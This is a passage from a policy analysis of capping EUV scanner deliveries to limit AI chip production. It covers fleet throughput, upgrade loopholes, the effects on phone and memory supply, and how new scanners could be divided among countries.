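where D is the dose. The fixed 10.2 seconds cover work such as moving and aligning the wafer. At a dose of 60, a wafer would take 43 seconds, and the scanner would expose 84 an hour. If it also stood idle for a tenth of its available time, it would average 75.

That match with Patel's figure may be a coincidence, but a dose of 60 is plausible. ASML rates its High-NA machines at a dose of 50, according to Tom's Hardware. Pellicles and worn collectors also reduce the light that reaches the wafer, which slows a scanner much as a higher dose would.

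The fleet also contains many older scanners. ASML had shipped 181 NXE:3400 and 3600 series machines by the end of 2022, more than half of the 340 scanners it has delivered to date. It originally rated all 181 at 160 wafers an hour or less.

Production records offer a check on the estimate. Charts presented by Maas and colleagues show that the total number of wafers exposed with EUV rose from 59 million at the end of 2021 to 111 million a year later, so chipmakers made 52 million passes in 2022. The number of scanners shipped to date averaged about 150 over the year, which gives 345,000 passes per scanner, or 44 per available hour at 90 per cent availability. The true average for working machines was higher, because some of the 150 were still in transit or being installed. The best scanner, a model rated at 160 wafers an hour, averaged over 2,900 a day for a week, or 121 an hour.

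The table applies these figures to today's fleet and to Patel's forecast for 2030, assuming 90 per cent availability and every scanner working on AI chips.

| Passes per available hour | Basis | Scanners per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 314 scanners | Gigawatts a year from 700 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | Fleet average in 2022 | 5.8 | 54 | 121 |
| 75 | Patel's assumption | 3.4 | 93 | 207 |
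| 121 | Best week of one scanner in 2022 | 2.1 | 150 | 334 |
| 220 | Rating of the NXE:3800E | 1.2 | 272 | 607 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of five. A fleet of mixed ages could not reach the bottom row, and the top row is out of date because newer models now make up much of the fleet. Patel's figure is a reasonable middle estimate, though it could easily be wrong by a third in either direction. Negotiators would need production records from ASML and the chipmakers before setting a cap. A cap based on the machines' ratings would probably be so high that nobody would have to change anything.

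### Upgrades to installed scanners

ASML regularly speeds up scanners it has already sold. The NXE:3800E began shipping in March 2024 at 195 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML raised this to 220 in 2025 and, according to its annual report, upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to match. In April 2026, ASML's *Transcript investor call Q1 2026* (2026) announced a further 10 wafers an hour, available immediately for every NXE:3800E. The owner of one of the first machines could therefore have increased its hourly output by 18 per cent in about two years without receiving a new scanner.

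Upgrades can also raise the output of older models. The 2023 roadmap from Maas and colleagues shows upgrade packages for 137, 145 and 160 wafers an hour alongside the NXE:3400B and NXE:3400C, which ASML originally rated at 112 and 135. This suggests a gain of about a fifth for each model.

Many upgrades leave little physical trace. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in July that much of the upgrade business is "software led" and takes little machine time, so customers see the improvement at once (ASML, 2026). An inspector who compared a scanner's serial numbers before and after such an upgrade would find no difference.

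Demand for upgrades is rising. In July, ASML expected its revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines to grow by over 30 per cent in 2026. By October it expected about 50 per cent, according to the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, and Dassen named upgrades as the main reason for the latest increase in the forecast. He said ASML was "very aggressively" developing more. These figures cover all of ASML's machines, so they do not show how much EUV capacity the upgrades added.

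A delivery cap would increase this demand. Patel estimates that the three and a half scanners needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs around $50 billion. If chipmakers could not buy more scanners, they could afford to pay far more than they do now for each extra wafer per hour.

### Stronger light sources

The light source offers the largest potential gain in speed. The source in ASML's first prototype produced one watt of EUV light in 2010, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Recent production models use about 600 watts, TechSpot reports, and in February 2026 ASML demonstrated 1,000.

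ASML's *Transcript video Q1 2026* (2026) gives a throughput of 330 wafers an hour in 2031 for Low-NA machines with a more powerful source. That is 50 per cent more than 220 wafers an hour, for 67 per cent more source power. Throughput rises less than power because the scanner still has to move, align and swap wafers. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, expects throughput to reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour eventually and concludes that source power will not limit it.

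A brighter light source would raise throughput more in a fab that uses high doses than in one that uses low doses. Under the formula for the NXE:3400C, 67 per cent more light would raise throughput by 26 per cent at a dose of 20, but by 44 per cent at a dose of 60.

It is less clear how many installed scanners could use a 1,000-watt source. TechSpot reports that an ASML researcher told Reuters the advance was compatible with the company's existing hardware architecture, but that does not mean ASML is offering to convert old machines. The roadmap published by Tom's Hardware lists the higher speeds under new models: 260 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800F, 300 for the NXE:4200G and 330 for the NXE:4200H. It dates the NXE:4200H to 2032 or 2033, somewhat later than ASML's own statement does. Stronger light is also not enough by itself. The NXE:3800E needed faster wafer stages and a new wafer handler,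 as well as a better source, to reach 220 wafers an hour.

Converting an old scanner could still be worthwhile if new ones were unavailable. The fab would replace the source, stages and wafer handler, and keep the optics and frame. Under the registry rules suggested earlier, the converted machine would remain the same scanner, and a delivery cap that counted only complete machines would not limit such conversions.

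### Availability, idle time and dose

Better availability can increase output only a little. SemiWiki put EUV availability at just under 90 per cent in 2022, with about 93 per cent for the NXE:3600D and 95 per cent for DUV machines. Moving from 90 to 95 per cent would raise output by 5.6 per cent, and even 100 per cent availability would raise it by only 11 per cent. High-NA machines have more room to improve. Their availability is still below that of mature equipment, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*.

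Idle time probably matters more. The best scanner's weekly output was almost three times the 2022 fleet average. Some of this gap came from machines that were new, being installed or reserved for development, but the rest was capacity that fabs could have used. Scarcity already encourages them to use it. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes part of ASML's growth in service and upgrade sales in 2025 to customers using their machines more heavily. Under a delivery cap, a fab might keep more wafers queued in front of each scanner, move test work to other times or build spare capacity into the cheaper steps around it.

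A fab can also raise throughput by lowering the dose. On the NXE:3400C, cutting it from 60 to 45 would shorten each pass from 43 to 35 seconds and increase the number of passes per hour by about 23 per cent. But fewer photons would then strike each feature, so random variation would cause more printing defects. A more sensitive photoresist reduces exposure time but does not remove this problem. If the lower dose spoiled 10 per cent of the chips, output of working chips would rise by only about 11 per cent.

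Neither change needs ASML's permission or a new part. An agreement that controlled upgrades through ASML would therefore not control them.

### Fewer passes for each working chip

A chipmaker can also make more chips with the same number of passes by moving some EUV layers to immersion DUV scanners, or by using a High-NA scanner for layers that would otherwise need several Low-NA exposures. Malik reports in *The Future Of EUV* that Intel found High-NA could replace three exposures with one on some layers.

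The current trend, however, is towards more EUV passes. Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that ASML expects the number of EUV layers to rise at the 1.4-nanometre node and more noticeably at the one after it. TSMC plans to use Low-NA multipatterning instead of High-NA at 1.4 nanometres, which would add still more passes. DRAM makers are using more EUV too, because a single EUV exposure is cheaper than DUV multipatterning, as Fouquet explains in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). If each wafer needs more passes, a fixed number of scanners would yield fewer wafers each year, though each wafer could hold more transistors.

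Chipmakers under a cap would have to choose between printing more wafers on an older node and printing fewer on a finer one.

A fab that raises its yield, the share of its chips that work, from 70 to 84 per cent gets a fifth more working chips from the same number of scanner passes. Yields usually start low on a new process and rise as engineers find the causes of defects. Yield cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a fab already at 80 per cent can gain at most 25 per cent more working chips.

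### Larger masks for High-NA scanners

In September 2026, Samsung and TSMC joined Intel in agreeing to adopt larger masks for High-NA scanners, a change that could raise the machines' output by 40 per cent, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). That figure comes from Marco Pieters, ASML's chief technology officer. TNW's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks* quotes him as saying the gain depends on the whole industry succeeding.

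With today's 6-inch masks, a High-NA scanner makes about twice as many exposures per wafer as a Low-NA one, and it loses time between them. Stitching slows it further. The roadmap in Tom's Hardware lists the current EXE:5200B at 175 wafers an hour without stitching and 135 with it. A 12-inch mask would remove both delays.

The new masks will add almost nothing to a fixed fleet's output in the next five years. TSMC (2026) gives 2031 as the target for a pilot production line for the masks, and 2033 for scanners that can use them in advanced production. Existing High-NA scanners might need extensive conversion, if ASML can convert them at all. Only ten High-NA scanners are now operating, so even if each made 40 per cent more passes, the fleet's total would rise by only about 1 per cent.

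The effect would be larger if High-NA machines made up much of the fleet, which could happen only if deliveries continued. A delivery cap that counted each High-NA scanner as one machine would then encourage chipmakers to use their quota on the more productive type.

### More computing power from each wafer

Better chip design gets more computing power from each wafer, even if the number of passes and working chips stays the same. Patel compares Hopper and Blackwell, two generations of Nvidia processors made on the same process node. He puts the difference in their performance at about 20 times when they run the AI models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Their raw arithmetic speeds differ by only two or three times. Most of the remaining gain comes from moving data faster between chips, which matters because large models run on many chips at once.

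The gain per wafer is smaller than the 20-fold figure. A Blackwell processor contains two large pieces of silicon where a Hopper contains one, so if the figure compares single processors, the gain per unit of silicon is closer to 10-fold. The 20-fold figure also applies to one kind of task at one speed. Measured by raw arithmetic, the gain per unit of silicon would be at most 1.5-fold.

Patel says that over a longer period, Nvidia's performance triples or quadruples every two years. If the silicon in each processor doubles in that time, performance per unit of silicon grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2, which compounds to a factor of 2.8 to 5.7 over five years. Some of this gain comes from moving to finer nodes, so a chipmaker that stayed on an old node to save EUV passes would probably gain less.

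Better software also increases the useful output of each chip. Patel points out that an older Nvidia chip, the H100, can produce more tokens with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than it could with the much weaker GPT-4. Neither a scanner cap nor any other limit on chip production would affect that kind of progress.

### A five-year example with no deliveries

Suppose ASML delivers no new scanners for five years and all 314 stay in service. The second assumption is only slightly optimistic, because ASML estimates that about 95 per cent of the lithography machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The fleet can initially make about 186 million passes a year, at Patel's 75 an hour per scanner and 90 per cent availability.

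The low case assumes another upgrade the size of the latest one, slightly better availability and somewhat higher yields, but also a rise in EUV passes per wafer from 20 to 22. In the high case, new sources and stages raise the rating of half the fleet from 230 to 330, and smaller upgrades raise the rating of the other half by about a fifth. Fabs also reduce idle time, cut doses by a quarter and need only 16 EUV passes per wafer. For simplicity, memory wafers change in the same proportion.

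| Source of growth | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades and stronger light sources | × 1.05 | × 1.30 |
| Availability | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| Less idle time | × 1.00 | × 1.10 |
| Lower dose | × 1.00 | × 1.20 |
| **Yearly wafer passes** | **× 1.07** | **× 1.82** |
| EUV passes per wafer | × 0.91 | × 1.25 |
| Yield | × 1.05 | × 1.20 |
| **Yearly working chips** | **× 1.02** | **× 2.73** |
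| Chip design | × 2.8 | × 5.7 |
| **Yearly production of computing power** | **about × 3** | **about × 15** |

Lower doses yield a gain of 20 per cent here, rather than the 23 per cent calculated earlier, because a stronger source already shortens exposures and leaves less time to save. Larger High-NA masks are not included here because they would arrive too late.

In the high case, the existing scanners make as many extra passes as about 260 new ones would at today's pace. ASML plans to deliver about 230 new scanners from mid-2026 to the end of 2028. Upgrades and better operation could therefore match more than two years of deliveries, at a time when ASML is expanding rapidly. Measured in Rubin chips, the fleet's maximum output would rise from 93 to about 250 gigawatts a year.

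The high case is unlikely because it requires every gain to happen together, and some of them conflict. Cutting doses tends to lower yields, and using fewer EUV passes may mean staying on an older node, where chips improve more slowly. The low case is probably too cautious about throughput, given that the NXE:3800E gained 18 per cent in two years. Yearly passes seem more likely to rise by 20 to 50 per cent over five years, though no public data can settle this.

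Chip design contributes more than any other item in both cases. In the low case, a freeze on scanner deliveries would hold the number of chips almost steady, but the computing power that fabs produced each year would still triple.

### How caps would have to treat upgrades

A delivery cap doesn't limit any of the gains in the table, and it could also fail to limit gains from the deliveries it allowed. In Benzinga's transcript, Dassen explains that when ASML raises its output by 30 per cent in 2027, customers will get about 45 per cent more wafer capacity because the average new scanner will be more productive. If a cap let chipmakers replace old machines one for one, a fab could swap an NXE:3400B rated at 112 wafers an hour for an NXE:3800F rated at 260 without adding to the number of scanners.

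A capacity cap that counts actual passes accounts for the first four items in the table, because a fab that upgraded its scanners would reach its yearly allowance sooner. The cap doesn't account for the number of EUV passes per wafer, yield or chip design, which all increase the value of each pass.

Counting passes also leaves spare capacity. In the high case, the fleet could make 338 million passes a year, but the cap would allow only 186 million. A country that left the agreement could raise its output by 82 per cent almost immediately, which would remove much of the advantage of controlling machines.

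The parties could prevent this by limiting rated capacity as well as actual use. A standard test would rate each scanner, and each holder would have a limit on the sum of its ratings. A fab with a limit of 5,060 wafers an hour could have 23 scanners rated at 220. It could upgrade them to 230 only if it retired one. The test should include a high dose as well as ASML's usual 30 mJ/cm², or it would understate the effect of a stronger source.

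Restrictions on servicing ASML's DUV scanners in China already forbid the company from raising an installed system's throughput by more than 1 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML could apply the same rule to EUV scanners, but it would have to cover spare parts too. A more reflective collector can make a scanner faster even when engineers install it as a routine replacement, so ASML would need to set a maximum speed in the software. A holder might find a way to remove that limit, so inspectors would check the software version and repeat the standard test.

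A ban on all upgrades would be simpler, but it would block some that improve accuracy or save electricity, and a fab might need those to keep its yields up. Letting fabs install them while holding scanner speed constant would avoid most of this harm.

High-NA passes need separate treatment because one can replace up to three Low-NA passes. At Patel's pace, the ten High-NA scanners now in operation would make about 6 million passes a year, enough to replace up to 18 million Low-NA passes. A capacity cap could count each High-NA pass as three, but this would count too many passes against a fab for layers where a High-NA pass replaces only one or two. Separate caps for the two types would avoid the need to agree on a conversion rate.

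None of these rules deals with better chip design. To hold the yearly production of computing power steady, the parties would have to keep reducing the number of passes they allow. Given the low case's figures for passes per wafer, yield and design, the allowance would have to fall by about 18 per cent a year, to 37 per cent of its original level after five years. In the high case, it would have to fall by about 35 per cent a year. Chipmakers would be unlikely to accept such cuts, so a limit on the computing power of the AI chips themselves would probably be easier to negotiate.

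## Effects on phones, computers and other non-AI chips

Under a cap, AI companies could outbid other buyers, including the makers of phones, laptops and servers, who need EUV-made processors and ordinary memory. Phones and computers might therefore become scarce before AI chips did.

### How much EUV capacity goes to AI

TSMC makes a wide range of chips on its 3-nanometre process, N3. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists Apple's recent iPhone and Mac processors, high-end phone chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek, and Intel's PC processors. Amazon uses N3 for its general-purpose server processor, and several companies use it for the switches that connect machines in a data centre.

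Estimates of AI's share differ greatly. Epoch AI calculated how many advanced wafers the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025, while Chiam and colleagues modelled demand for N3 alone.

| What the estimate covers | Year | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3- to 5-nanometre logic wafers (Epoch AI) | 2025 | about 12% |
| TSMC's N3 wafers (Chiam and colleagues) | 2026 | just under 60% |
| TSMC's N3 wafers (Chiam and colleagues) | 2027, forecast | 86% |
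| DRAM wafers used for high-bandwidth memory (calculated below) | 2026 | 22–28% |

The first two figures are compatible. In 2025, most AI processors were made with 5-nanometre-family processes, and N3 mainly served phones and personal computers. The main AI processors are moving to N3 in 2026. The definitions also differ. Chiam and colleagues include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* counts only the AI processors of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and puts all other demand, including Apple's and Qualcomm's, in a residual category.

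TSMC's sales are a less precise guide because its high-performance computing category includes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers. That category brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21 per cent, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM used in AI processors, takes up an estimated 22 to 28 per cent of DRAM wafers. This range is based on an estimate by Chiam and colleagues that cutting shipments of consumer devices by a quarter would free 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM, about 7 per cent of total DRAM demand and nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand. Those percentages imply that HBM makes up about 9 per cent of all DRAM, measured in bits, and it needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM. HBM's share of DRAM made with EUV is probably higher,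 since older generations of DRAM do not use EUV, but there appears to be no public figure.

There is no public figure for AI's share of all EUV passes. Patel expects American data centres to add roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. At his figure of 2 million passes per gigawatt, that would take 40 million passes, or 22 per cent of the 186 million the fleet can make in a year. A reasonable rough estimate for the whole world is 30 per cent, though many of the chips installed in 2026 are older types that need a different number of passes.

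### Why AI chips would feel a cap last

An AI company can absorb a large increase in wafer prices because processor wafers are a small part of its costs. Epoch AI finds that logic silicon makes up 13 to 14 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, while memory makes up 63 per cent. Doubling the price of processor wafers would raise the component cost by about 14 per cent, and the cost of a finished data centre by much less.

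Suppose AI starts with 30 per cent of a fixed 186 million passes, and its use of passes grows by 25 per cent a year.

| Year | AI passes (millions) | AI's share | Passes left for other chips (millions) | AI chips, in gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 30% | 130 | 28 |
| 1 | 70 | 38% | 116 | 35 |
| 2 | 87 | 47% | 99 | 44 |
| 3 | 109 | 59% | 77 | 54 |
| 4 | 136 | 73% | 50 | 68 |
| 5 | 170 | 92% | 16 | 85 |

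Production of AI chips triples over five years with no increase in total passes, and the capacity left for making other chips falls by 88 per cent. If each wafer also yielded about three times as much computing power by then, as in the low case of the earlier five-year example, yearly production of AI computing power would rise about ninefold.

The last two rows are unrealistic, because some other buyers would also pay high prices. Banks need servers, and many people would pay more for a good phone. If other chips always keep a share *f* of the passes, and AI starts with a share *s*, AI's use of passes can grow by a factor of

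$$G = \frac{1 - f}{s}$$

before the cap stops it. With *s* at 30 per cent and *f* at 40 per cent, AI production could double. If AI already had 60 per cent of the passes and could take everything else, it could grow by only two-thirds. The harm to other buyers before a cap restricts AI therefore depends heavily on AI's share when the cap begins.

Chipmakers do not allocate wafers by price alone, however. Patel says TSMC has not been raising its prices and prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors, whose demand it considers more stable. Nvidia secured much of its supply by committing to orders earlier than its competitors. Apple still has most of TSMC's 2-nanometre output in 2026, and Patel expects TSMC to trim Apple's orders slightly rather than drop the company. Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Apple-TSMC*, put Apple's share of TSMC's revenue at 20 per cent in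 2025, down from a peak of 25 per cent. These practices would slow AI chips from displacing other chips, but Chiam and colleagues report that AI customers already get clear priority over consumer electronics on N3.

### Is there any phone and computer capacity left to take?

Patel said in March 2026 that no more capacity could be shifted from phones and personal computers to AI. If he is right, a cap would restrict AI almost at once, and the strongest objection to a cap would be much less persuasive.

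His own firm's figures support only part of this. Chiam and colleagues, who also work at SemiAnalysis, expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and described them as a possible "release valve". Moving a quarter of those wafers to AI would provide enough silicon for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, or roughly 2 gigawatts' worth. Moving all of them would provide enough for about 8 gigawatts.

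By 2027 the claim is more accurate for N3, since AI would have 86 per cent of the wafers and could grow by at most another 16 per cent by taking the rest. But some phone chips will have moved from N3 to the 2-nanometre process, which also needs EUV scanners. A cap on all scanners would let chipmakers reassign that capacity to AI too. They can also move machines between processes. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company was converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips and sharing capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes.

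Memory gives Patel's claim more support. Chiam and colleagues estimate that halving shipments of consumer devices would free about 14 per cent of all DRAM. In bits, that is more than 1.5 times the demand for HBM, but HBM needs so much more wafer area per bit that the freed wafers would raise its output by only 40 to 53 per cent. AI servers also use ordinary DRAM, though, and could use the freed memory directly.

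Patel's claim is therefore fairly accurate for N3 in 2027 but not for the whole EUV fleet. Later in the same interview, he predicted that phone sales would fall sharply, freeing memory for AI.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Phone and computer makers have already lost out to AI in a shortage of memory chips. The market research firm IDC names demand from AI data centres as the main cause, and Patel adds that memory makers had built few new fabs after losing money in 2023. Although no cap was involved, the shortage is useful evidence that phone and computer makers lose out when chip supply cannot keep up with demand.

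IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14 per cent in 2026 and the average phone price to rise by 28.7 per cent, according to Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. IDC also expects shipments of personal computers to fall by 13.9 per cent. These forecasts have changed considerably. In February, IDC expected the average phone price to rise by only 14 per cent. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, expected a steeper fall in phone shipments.

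The effect is largest on cheap phones. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to ship about 180 million in 2027. That drop of 353 million is larger than the expected fall in the whole market, from 1.27 billion to 953 million. Shipments of phones above $200 would therefore rise slightly, from about 735 million to 773 million, partly because some models that used to cost less than $200 now cost more. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that selling fewer cheap phones also raises the average price, even if no other phone becomes more expensive.

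Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone, and the phone's maker has less profit to absorb a price increase. Patel estimates that higher memory and storage prices add about $150 to the cost of making an iPhone, which Apple can partly absorb or pass on to buyers. A company selling a $100 phone can do neither. Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called phones below $100, a market of 171 million devices, "permanently uneconomical", and expected sales to fall most steeply in the Middle East and Africa. Companies with expensive models and secure supplies are gaining market share. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) lists Apple and Samsung as the companies gaining share and Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo among those losing it.

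Similarly, Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that memory costs are pushing affordable computers out of the market.

Many cheap phones use processors made without EUV, so if a scanner cap caused a shortage of EUV logic wafers, it would first affect expensive phones, whose buyers can better afford higher prices. Cheap phones would suffer mainly through memory, as they do in the current memory shortage. The effects of a cap could also last longer than that shortage. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, once new memory capacity is available, but a cap could stop memory makers from buying the EUV scanners they would need to add capacity when prices are high.

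### Quotas by end use

The parties could protect other chips by limiting AI to a fixed share of EUV passes, such as 30 per cent. Enforcing this would take more than the sealed counters proposed earlier, which would record how many passes a scanner made but not what it printed. Each counter would also have to record which mask was in use, and inspectors would need a list showing which chip each mask belonged to. They could check the list by comparing finished chips taken from the line with the declared designs. Chipmakers would dislike this much more than a simple count, since it would reveal how many chips each customer had ordered.

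Even a perfect record of what a fab printed would not show where the chips went. A server processor can run a bank's database or manage the work of an AI cluster. Wei told investors that AI agents were reviving demand for these processors in AI data centres. Leaving them out of the quota would let AI companies get part of their silicon outside it, but counting every server processor as an AI chip would restrict ordinary computing too.

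Inspectors would have to follow the chips to data centres to tell the two uses apart. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do this for AI chips by tracking them from production, monitoring how their owners use them, and banning groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors outside monitored sites. An end-use quota that covered server processors would need similar checks on many ordinary data centres. Parties that could carry out all those checks could limit AI computing directly and would have less need for a scanner cap.

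Regulators could instead define AI chips by the parts that few other products use. In 2025, the four designers in Epoch AI's study used over 90 per cent, by value, of the world's HBM and of CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors and memory together. A limit on either would target AI chips much more precisely than a limit on EUV passes. Designers could try to get around such a limit by attaching ordinary DRAM to an AI processor, but Patel's figures suggest that this would cut the rate of data transfer per length of chip edge by a factor of 20 to 40. Such chips would be poor substitutes for most work, though they might serve for tasks where speed matters little. Companies could also use other packaging methods, such as Intel's EMIB, so the definition would have to cover those.

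### Reserved wafers for other chips

Another approach is to reserve a minimum number of passes for non-AI chips, for example 130 million of the 186 million. Inspectors would then have to check that the chips printed with those passes went into the products their makers had declared. They could compare a phone company's processor deliveries with its phone shipments and look for unexplained stocks or resales.

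Companies could also divert general-purpose chips from the reserve to AI. A company could order server processors and later sell them to an AI data centre. It could also buy powerful desktop computers and link them to run AI models, so even a chip that did go into a computer might be used for AI.

A reserve would not guarantee that anyone could make the finished products. Phone makers need memory as well as processors, and in 2026 they might have had wafers reserved for phones they could not sell at a profit. The chipmaker's scanners would then sit idle while AI companies offered high prices for the same capacity. The parties could let the chipmaker release unused passes after a fixed period, but phone and AI companies might then collude to keep phone orders below the reserve.

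### Exemptions for memory

The parties could also leave memory fabs out of the cap, so that makers of phones and computers would not have to compete for a fixed supply of DRAM. This would exempt a large part of the market, since memory makers provided half of ASML's system revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026).

Inspectors would have to check that the exempt scanners stayed in memory production. Patel says a fab cannot quickly switch from memory to logic because the two need different sets of machines, though he says the lithography tools differ least. A chipmaker could therefore stockpile scanners in exempt memory fabs and later move some to a logic fab. The registry would show the move, but the agreement would have to forbid it or count the scanner's passes toward the cap from then on. Samsung, which makes both kinds of chip, would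 need a clear boundary between its memory and logic lines.

A full exemption would also help AI companies by letting memory makers expand production of HBM, which was one of the main limits on AI chips in 2025. The parties could exempt only ordinary DRAM, but inspectors would then have to follow the wafers to the later steps where memory makers stack the chips into HBM.

Even then, much of the extra memory could go to AI. Chiam and colleagues report that each processor managing the AI chips in Nvidia's newest servers has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as in the previous generation. That is as much as 128 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each. Servers for other work use the same kind of memory, so inspectors could not tell from the DRAM chips alone whether they were for AI servers.

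## Dividing a limited number of new scanners

ASML's customers already want more EUV scanners than the company can build. Heise online reports that ASML can raise production only gradually and depends heavily on suppliers such as Zeiss and TRUMPF. By July 2026, ASML had sold nearly all its EUV capacity for 2027 and taken many orders for 2028, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*. In October, Fouquet said in the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* that even two successive increases of 30 per cent would not meet demand. A delivery cap would make this shortage much worse, and governments would have to decide who got the machines.

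### Who is waiting for scanners

ASML does not publish its rules for ranking customers. Chipmakers mostly secure machines by ordering years ahead, though their fabs must also be ready to receive them. Price matters too. ASML has finished talks with its main customers about charging more for more productive machines, and expects the full effect from 2028.

ASML stopped publishing the value of new orders in 2026, so the best evidence comes from its customers.

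| Buyer | What is public | EUV scanners |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Contract for delivery by the end of 2027 | about 30 (analyst's estimate) |
| Samsung | Reported order for one new fab | about 20 |
| TSMC | No order disclosed | unknown |
| Micron | Total capital spending only | unknown |
| Intel | High-NA machines already in use | unknown |
| Rapidus | Production targets | about 10 needed (calculated below) |
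| Terafab | Possible needs up to 2030 | up to 100, not a firm order |

SK Hynix's commitment is the best documented because the company had to file it with the stock exchange. The contract is worth €6.9 billion, including installation, according to Seok. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite an analyst at the research firm Bernstein who estimates that it covers 30 machines over two years, which works out at about €230 million each. Samsung's order is less certain because The Technology Express' *Samsung Lands $7.4B EUV Deal for AI Chip Fab Expansion* attributes it to industry sources. Together, the two Korean companies would take about 50 of the roughly 150 Low-NA machines that ASML plans to deliver in 2026 and 2027.

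Micron planned to spend about $27 billion on plant and equipment in its 2026 financial year, according to S&P Global (2026), but did not say how much of that was for EUV. Rapidus wants to increase output from 6,000 wafers a month to about 25,000 within a year of starting production, according to TrendForce's *ASML's High-NA EUV for 2027-28* (2026). At 20 EUV passes per wafer and Patel's figure of 591,000 passes per scanner a year, it would need about ten scanners, up from two or three.

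The largest potential buyer is Terafab, a joint venture between Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX that plans to make its own chips in Texas. It has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV scanners by 2030, worth about $40 billion, according to *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026). That would be nearly a quarter of ASML's deliveries from 2027 to 2030, assuming that output reaches 110 scanners a year in 2028 and stays there. Terafab would need about 190 scanners to meet its 2032 target of 300,000 logic wafers and 700,000 memory wafers a month, if each logic wafer takes 20 EUV passes and each memory wafer takes five.

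ASML seems to doubt the plan. In July, Dassen said that the company's expansion plans took Terafab into account. By December, 快科技's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026) reported that ASML had left almost all of this demand out of its internal forecasts because it considered Musk's schedule too aggressive. Prior's *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla (NASDAQ* (2026) reports that Terafab's first machine has already slipped from late 2026 to early 2027 because its test line is not ready.

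### Six ways to divide 20 scanners

Suppose governments allow ASML to deliver 20 new scanners a year, less than a third of its planned shipments for 2026. The orders from SK Hynix and Samsung alone would use up two and a half years of that allowance. If the cap began in 2027, ASML would have to cancel or postpone about 65 of the 85 machines it planned to build. Those 65 would be worth about €15 billion at SK Hynix's price. The parties would have to agree on who would compensate the buyers and ASML, or phase the cap in after the existing orders were filled.

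Nobody has published each country's holdings, so the example assumes that Taiwan has 50 per cent of existing scanners, South Korea 30, the United States 15 and Japan 5. It leaves out Europe for simplicity. The rows for frozen and equal shares follow from these assumptions, but the other rows are guesses about how companies would behave.

| Rule | Taiwan | South Korea | United States | Japan | China |
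|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares frozen at today's holdings | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal national quotas | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Auction closed to China | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal quotas with trading | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditions on conduct | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Under a replacement rule, a chipmaker could receive a new scanner only after inspectors had watched it destroy an old one. This favours companies with many ageing machines, mainly TSMC and Samsung. Terafab has no scanners to scrap, so it would have to buy an old one to destroy, and the seller could charge a high price. The rule also lets capacity grow, because new machines are faster. Replacing 20 of the oldest scanners could add as much capacity as installing 11 new ones without scrapping any.

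Freezing each country's share would be simple and would suit Taiwan. Japan would get one scanner a year, so Rapidus would wait about eight years for the machines it wants within one year, even if no other Japanese fab took any. Chipmakers would also rush to order as soon as they heard that negotiations had begun, because deliveries before the freeze could raise their country's share. If South Korea received half of the next 100 deliveries before the freeze, its share would rise from 30 to 35 per cent, which would entitle it to one extra scanner a year.

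Equal quotas would benefit Japan and China at the expense of Taiwan and South Korea. China's four scanners could process about 118,000 wafers a year, and each year's quota would add the same capacity again. The rule would also require deciding who counts as a country, and Beijing would object to a national quota for Taiwan. The World Trade Organization avoided a similar dispute by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". A sixth member would reduce each member's quota to about three scanners, so existing members would have a reason to keep others out.

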